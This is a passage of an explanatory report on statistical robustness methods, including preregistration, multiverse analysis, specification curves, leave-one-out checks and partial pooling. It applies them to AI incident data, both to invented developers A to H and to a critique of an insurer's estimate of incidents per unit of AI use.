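Results from psychology are mixed too. A comparison of 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered group, although the preregistered studies typically had larger samples. Maziarz cites a finding that about half of preregistered psychology experiments did not report all their registered hypotheses. Preregistration does little good if nobody compares it with the paper, so the trial guidelines treat an independent check that the registration is complete and predates the data as a higher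 level of transparency than posting the registration.

Maziarz also argues that researchers can build a preferred result into the plan, which he calls "pre-hacking". If small changes in method alter the answer, different teams can each preregister a version likely to produce something new. Similarly, a developer could preregister incidents per message and its critic could preregister incidents per user, and both could follow their plans exactly but publish opposite rankings.

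### Preregistration and theory

Szollosi and colleagues make a more basic objection in *Is preregistration worthwhile?*, whose earlier version called preregistration "redundant, at best". They argue that what a statistical test can reveal depends on how well its model matches the theory behind it. If the match is poor, fixing the analysis in advance does not improve it, and they see little reason to expect writing a plan to lead researchers to better theories.

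The objection applies to the plan for developers A to H. The plan's safety score might mostly measure published policies, while the incidents it counts might mostly be scams by anonymous users whom those policies do not affect. A correlation near zero would then be weak evidence about whether safety testing works, even if the analyst followed the plan perfectly.

*Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) replies by defending preregistration as harm reduction, which can prevent some false positives without producing good theories. Maziarz also describes Lakens's argument that preregistration lets others judge whether a test could have proved the prediction wrong. Mark Rubin objects that preregistration helps them do so only if researchers are not allowed to deviate from the plan.

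These replies are reasons to think preregistration is not redundant, but a preregistered outcome can still be badly chosen. The plan for the eight developers should therefore also state which safety practice the score measures and which incidents that practice could prevent. If the practice is testing models for dangerous advice before release, the primary outcome should be harm from dangerous advice, even though this leaves fewer incidents to count.

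## Showing how the result depends on the choices

A preregistered plan commits the analyst to one primary specification, but a reader who would have chosen another still wants to know its result. Most AI incident data were public before anyone could write a plan for analyzing them, so reporting results under alternative specifications is often the best available protection against selective reporting.

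### Multiverse analysis

A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable specification and reports all the results. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Sara Steegen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method by reanalyzing a study linking women's menstrual cycles to their religious and political attitudes. The original researchers could have estimated fertility, classified relationships and excluded participants in several ways. Combining the options gave more than 100 versions of the data, and the p-values for a single effect ranged from below 0.05 to close to 1.

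The analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, then runs the analysis with every combination that makes sense. The filings study did this on a small scale by matching incidents to company warnings at three levels of detail.

Suppose an analyst studying developers A to H is unsure which of three scalings to use for the incident rates and whether to include H. Combining these choices gives six possible correlations between the incident rates and the safety score.

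| Scale for incident rates | All eight developers | Without H |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | −0.08 | −0.89 |
| Logarithms | −0.24 | −0.89 |
| Ranks | −0.26 | −0.89 |

The scale hardly matters, and the whole conclusion depends on H. Reporting only that "half of the specifications show a strong relationship" would hide this. A good multiverse report therefore compares the results option by option, so that readers know which choice to argue about.

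### Specification curves and the joint test

A table of hundreds of specifications is unreadable. *Specification Curve Analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) proposes a graph instead. The upper half shows the estimates from lowest to highest, and marks in the lower half show which options produced each one. If all the high estimates share an option, its marks line up beneath them.

"Specification Curve Analysis" reanalyzes a study claiming that hurricanes with female names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. It reports results for 1,728 specifications, and fewer than one in twenty were significant.

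Counting significant specifications is not a test in itself, because they all use the same data. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore test the whole curve at once. For the eight developers, the analyst would

1. choose a summary of the curve, such as the median estimate or the number of significant results in the expected direction;
2. shuffle the incident rates among the developers, which breaks any real link with the safety scores;
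3. run every specification on the shuffled data and compute the same summary;
4. repeat this thousands of times and report how often the shuffled summary is at least as extreme as the real one.

Shuffling works less well when the specifications include control variables, because it also breaks the relationship between the controls and the incident rates. In that case, the researchers subtract the estimated effect from the outcomes and draw new samples from the adjusted data.

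In the table above, three of six specifications are significant. In shuffled data, the six tests give 0.3 significant results on average, so three or more could occur up to 10% of the time. The true figure is probably nearer 5%, because the three scales usually agree. Treating the three significant tests as independent would instead put the chance of all three being false positives at 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. The 5% estimate also assumes that the analyst did not exclude H because of its incident rate. An analyst who did would also need to remove the worst-fitting developer in every shuffle, which would make the p-value larger.

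### Leaving out one or two developers

A leave-one-out analysis repeats the calculation with each unit removed in turn.

| Developer removed | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation among the other seven | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.89 |

The correlations range from −0.89 to 0.17, but only the one with H removed is strong. Reporting only the range would give the impression that the result is unstable in general, so the report should also name H as the developer responsible.

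Removing two developers at a time can reveal a pair that hide each other's influence. Cook's distance can miss such a pair because it measures the effect of removing one developer at a time. Of the 28 pairs here, removing any of the seven that include H gives a correlation between −0.91 and −0.83, and removing any of the other 21 gives one between −0.11 and 0.34, so no second developer has a comparable effect.

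A leave-one-out range is not a confidence interval. Removing any one developer other than H leaves the correlation between −0.11 and 0.17, while the 95% confidence interval for all eight developers runs from −0.74 to 0.66. The narrower range shows only that no single developer other than H changes the estimate much, and a sample of eight different developers could still give a very different estimate.

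The method also can't reveal an earlier exclusion. Suppose an analyst deletes H, then runs a leave-one-out analysis on the remaining seven developers. The correlations range from −0.91 to −0.83, and all seven are statistically significant. The result looks very robust, but it would not survive restoring H. Analysts should therefore restore any excluded units before running the leave-one-out analysis.

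### How few observations can overturn a result

A large dataset has too many possible groups of observations to test the effect of removing each one. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager developed a shortcut that finds approximately the smallest share of the data whose removal would reverse a conclusion.

Their method calculates, for each observation, how much the estimate would change if the analyst gave that observation slightly less weight. It then sorts the observations by this influence and adds up the largest values in one direction until the total is big enough to change the sign or significance of the result. The analyst then reruns the regression without those observations to confirm the change.

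Broderick and colleagues applied it to several influential economic studies. In a trial of small loans in Mexico with more than 16,000 households, removing a single household changed the sign of the estimated effect on business profits. They found that this fragility depends mainly on the size of the effect relative to the noise, so a larger sample does not necessarily remove it.

The approximation works badly with eight developers. For the slope of a regression line, the influence of unit i is

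ψ_i = (x_i − x̄) · e_i / Σ(x_j − x̄)²

where e_i is the residual. For H this is 3.5 × 5.58/42 = 0.465. Subtracting it from the slope of −0.095 predicts −0.56 without H, but the true value is −0.89. H has so much leverage that removing it moves the line much further than a slight reduction in its weight would suggest. Exact calculation is easy at this size anyway, since there are only eight single removals and 28 pairs.

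A conclusion that depends on a few observations may still be correct, because most of the total harm from AI may come from a few severe incidents. Readers can use the analysis to see which observations to check most carefully.

### Partial pooling

The methods so far use each developer fully or not at all. Bayesian partial pooling keeps all the developers but pulls extreme rates towards the group average, on the assumption that an unusually high or low rate is partly luck. In the simplest version,

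pooled estimate = w × (developer's own rate) + (1 − w) × (group average), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance due to luck and τ measures how much the developers' true rates differ. When luck is large compared with the true differences, w is small and the estimates move close to the average.

Suppose each of the eight invented developers had one unit of use, so its incident rate equals its number of incidents. The average is 6.75. Counts that follow the Poisson distribution have a variance equal to their average, so chance alone would give a variance of about 6.75. The observed variance is 8.5, which leaves 1.75 for real differences. This makes w about 0.21 and reduces H's estimate from 12 to 7.8.

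Most of H's excess therefore disappears, but this depends on a value of τ that data from eight developers can barely determine. A rough 95% interval for τ runs from 0 to about 5.

| Assumed τ | Weight on own rate | Estimate for G (observed 3) | Estimate for H (observed 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 3.8 | 10.9 |

At the top of the table the developers have the same estimated rate, and at the bottom H's rate is nearly three times G's. A Bayesian analyst handles this by putting a prior on τ, but with so few developers the prior strongly affects the estimates. Gelman's *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (2006) illustrates the problem with a well-known study of exam coaching in eight schools. A vague prior worked acceptably with all eight schools, but with only three it allowed implausibly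 large differences between them, so Gelman recommended priors that make such differences unlikely. An analyst of AI developers should show the estimates under several priors.

More data per developer reduces the problem. If each developer had ten units of use and its rate were unchanged, luck would contribute only about 0.7 to the variance of 8.5, and H's estimate would be 11.6. But partial pooling corrects only for luck, not for differences in how thoroughly developers record their incidents.

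### Incidents per unit of use since 2023

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026) contains one of the few leave-one-out analyses of AI incident data. It reports that frontier AI incidents per unit of use fell by over 80% from 2023 to 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) made the calculation, and most of the report's co-authors did not necessarily endorse it. AIUC is a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, and *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) lists a co-founder of Anthropic among its investors. AIUC has a commercial interest in showing that AI risk is insurable, although the report also warns that the worst incidents are becoming more costly.

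AIUC built an incident index from four series and a usage index from five. It divided each series by its own 2023 value and averaged the results.

| Series | Index | Data for 2023 | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database | Incidents | Yes | About 2-fold since 2023 |
| Lawsuits involving generative AI | Incidents | Yes | About 3-fold since 2023 |
| OpenAI's moderation actions, notices from users and reports of child abuse material | Incidents | Partly | 5.1-fold since 2024 |
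| Anthropic's banned accounts and reports of child abuse material | Incidents | Missing or zero | Not given |
| Gemini monthly users | Usage | Yes | Not given |
| ChatGPT weekly users | Usage | Yes | Not given |
| ChatGPT daily messages | Usage | Missing | 5.8-fold since 2024 |
| Tokens (units of text and other data) processed by AI models | Usage | Yes | Not given |
| Business spending on access to AI models, counted twice | Usage | Yes | 25-fold since 2023 |

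By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index was 19.26 times its 2023 level. Dividing the first by the second puts incidents relative to usage at 19.6% of the 2023 level, a fall of about 80%.

AIUC counted business spending twice to balance the four usage series that mostly reflect consumers. This choice probably matters little. If the usage index were a plain weighted average, counting spending once would lower it to about 18 and raise the final ratio from 19.6% to about 21%. Averaging growth multiples also gives the fastest-growing series the most influence. If one series grows 25-fold and another 4-fold, their ordinary average is 14.5, but their geometric mean, the square root of 25 × 4, is 10.

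However, the published numbers do not quite fit the description. Removing one of four series from a plain average of 3.77 could raise it to at most 3.77 × 4/3 = 5.03, and only if the removed series had fallen to zero. AIUC reports 5.94 after removing the AI Incident Database. Similarly, removing ChatGPT's weekly users could raise the usage index to at most 23.1, but AIUC reports 33.58. The likely reason is that some series have no 2023 value to divide by. AIUC does not explain the adjustment in enough detail for anyone to reproduce the indices.

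**Removing series.** AIUC recalculated the ratio without each of the nine series, then without each of the 36 possible pairs.

| Series removed | Incidents per unit of use in 2025 (2023 = 100%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| ChatGPT weekly users | 11.2% |
| Gemini monthly users | 24.9% |
| AI Incident Database | 30.9% |

Removing any one source still leaves a large fall in the ratio. Removing both the AI Incident Database and Gemini's users leaves a fall of about 61%. The ratio falls in 44 of the 45 combinations, and AIUC concludes that no single source or pair of sources drives the result.

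In the one exception, AIUC removed both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, and the incident index rose to 145.8 times its 2023 level, far faster than usage. AIUC attributes this partly to missing 2023 data, and a 146-fold rise is hard to believe. The exception still matters because it is the only one of the 45 combinations in which the incident index relies entirely on the companies' own records. The other 44 all include news-based incidents, lawsuits or both, so they cannot show whether the companies' records alone would support the decline.

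The combined indices imply an average fall of about 56% a year, but the only comparison that uses one company's incidents and usage gives a much smaller fall. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation measure grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. AIUC suggests that OpenAI became better at detecting violations, which would hide some real improvement. Also, OpenAI's moderation figures are for the EU, while its message counts are worldwide.

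AIUC left out a large group of OpenAI moderation actions from 2024 that removed "discoverable links" (links to shared ChatGPT conversations). These made up over 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year, and AIUC found none of this type in the 2025 data.

This exclusion appears to work against AIUC's conclusion. Suppose OpenAI took 500 actions in 2024, of which AIUC excluded 400, and 500 in 2025. The exclusion would make moderation appear to grow fivefold, from 100 actions to 500, when it had not grown. Including the excluded actions would therefore make incidents rise more slowly from 2024 to 2025 and the ratio fall faster.

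The effect on the change since 2023 is less certain because the EU data do not go back that far. If AIUC linked 2025 to 2023 through the 2024 value, restoring the actions would make the overall decline steeper. If it compared 2025 with 2023 directly, restoring them would change only the 2024 point, and the smooth decline might become a rise followed by a fall. Either way, the exclusion does not seem to have created the 80% decline, but AIUC did not publish a calculation that includes the actions.

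AIUC's reason for the exclusion is also doubtful. AIUC describes the removals as an automated response to OpenAI's decision to drop the discoverable-links feature. But OpenAI introduced the feature in 2025, according to Search Engine Journal, and withdrew it on 31 July that year, according to The Washington Times (2025). The withdrawal therefore cannot explain actions recorded in 2024. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 lists disabling shared links among the company's normal moderation measures, so at least some of the excluded actions may have been ordinary enforcement.

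The two reports are hard to compare even without the bulk action. The first covers only 319 days (17 February to 31 December 2024), while the second covers all of 2025, so a constant daily rate would produce 14% more actions in the second report. The second report also includes the video generator Sora and counts each action separately when OpenAI took several against the same content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* warns that figures may not be directly comparable between periods.

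The 45 combinations are not independent evidence, because each keeps at least seven of the nine series and all use the same three years. With three yearly values, a correlation between the year and the ratio must be stronger than 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level. Three different values in random order would fall from each year to the next one time in six. AIUC acknowledges that three points cannot establish a statistically significant trend and calls the analysis descriptive.

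Removing one series at a time can expose a problem with a single series, but not a bias that affects them all. The ratio, like the yearly totals in the incident databases, depends on the share of harmful events that anyone records. If the true rate of harm had stayed constant, that share would have had to fall about fivefold, to 19.6% of its 2023 level, to produce the reported decline. When each series is left out in turn, the required fall ranges from about threefold to ninefold.

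A fivefold fall is large but possible for news-based incidents. Usage grew about 19-fold, and newspapers and volunteer contributors could not easily expand their coverage that fast. A chatbot's false answer that made news in 2023 may be too ordinary to report in 2025. AIUC itself suspects that growing underreporting in the AI Incident Database heavily outweighs the effect of greater media attention. Lawsuits also depend on whether victims can find a legal theory and a lawyer. Company disclosures probably have the opposite bias, because better detection finds more violations.

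Errors in the usage index could also account for part of the decline. Newer reasoning models process many more tokens per request, and Google runs AI on ordinary searches, so tokens can grow much faster than the opportunities for harm. If the index were twice as high as it should be, the share of incidents recorded would need to fall only about 2.6-fold to explain the rest.

The analysis is good evidence that publicly recorded incidents grew more slowly than use. It is weaker evidence that AI became safer per use, and no evidence that total harm fell, since the incident index nearly quadrupled. AIUC lists many of these limitations, including the weight of consumer data in a report about business use, and notes that the ratio does not measure how severe the incidents were. These caveats fit the evidence better than the report's statement that the result is "robust to sensitivity tests", because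 those tests varied only which series AIUC included, not the averaging method, the estimates for missing data or the decision to exclude the bulk action.

### Weak specifications and false agreement

An analyst can also manipulate a multiverse by choosing which specifications to include. In the six-specification example, three results were significant. Suppose the analyst removes H in three ways (by a residual rule, by Cook's distance and by a control variable that applies only to H) and uses each with all three scales. Nine of the 12 specifications are then significant, which raises the share from 50% to 75%, although all nine estimates come from the same seven developers.

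Padding can also hide a real effect. A critic could add specifications that use a poor measure of safety or omit an essential control, then point out that most results are not significant. Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad make this argument in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021) and advise researchers to combine options only when there is good reason to consider them equivalent. If one option is clearly better, the worse ones do not belong in the same multiverse. If researchers don't know which is better, they should treat the options as competing assumptions and show the results separately.

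Simonsohn and colleagues set similar conditions for a specification curve. Each specification should be a sensible test of the question, be statistically valid, and not duplicate another. Researchers can still disagree about which ones qualify, and Vaccaro calls agreement among hand-picked checks an "illusion of robustness". Researchers should therefore fix the list before seeing the results.

Agreement among valid specifications is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies. If all the specifications rely on the AI Incident Database, they all share its dependence on English-language news. A new dataset with different weaknesses would be more informative than many more analyses of the old one.

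### A reporting checklist

An analysis of AI developers' safety or incident data should report

- the unit of analysis, the number of independent units and, if there are few, their names;
- how the analyst selected, merged, dated and assigned incidents, and what measure of exposure they used;
- which choices the analyst made before seeing the outcomes, with a link to the dated plan, and which were post hoc;
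- how many outcomes, predictors, groups and specifications the analyst tried, including those with no clear result;
- the estimate and its confidence interval, alongside any p-value;
- every excluded unit or event, the reason for excluding it and the result with it restored;
- the leave-one-out range and the name of the unit that changes the result most;
- the results of other reasonable specifications, grouped by the choice that separates them;
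- how large a change in recording or an error in exposure would have to be to cancel the finding;
- who paid for the analysis, what interest they have in the result, and where readers can find the data and code.
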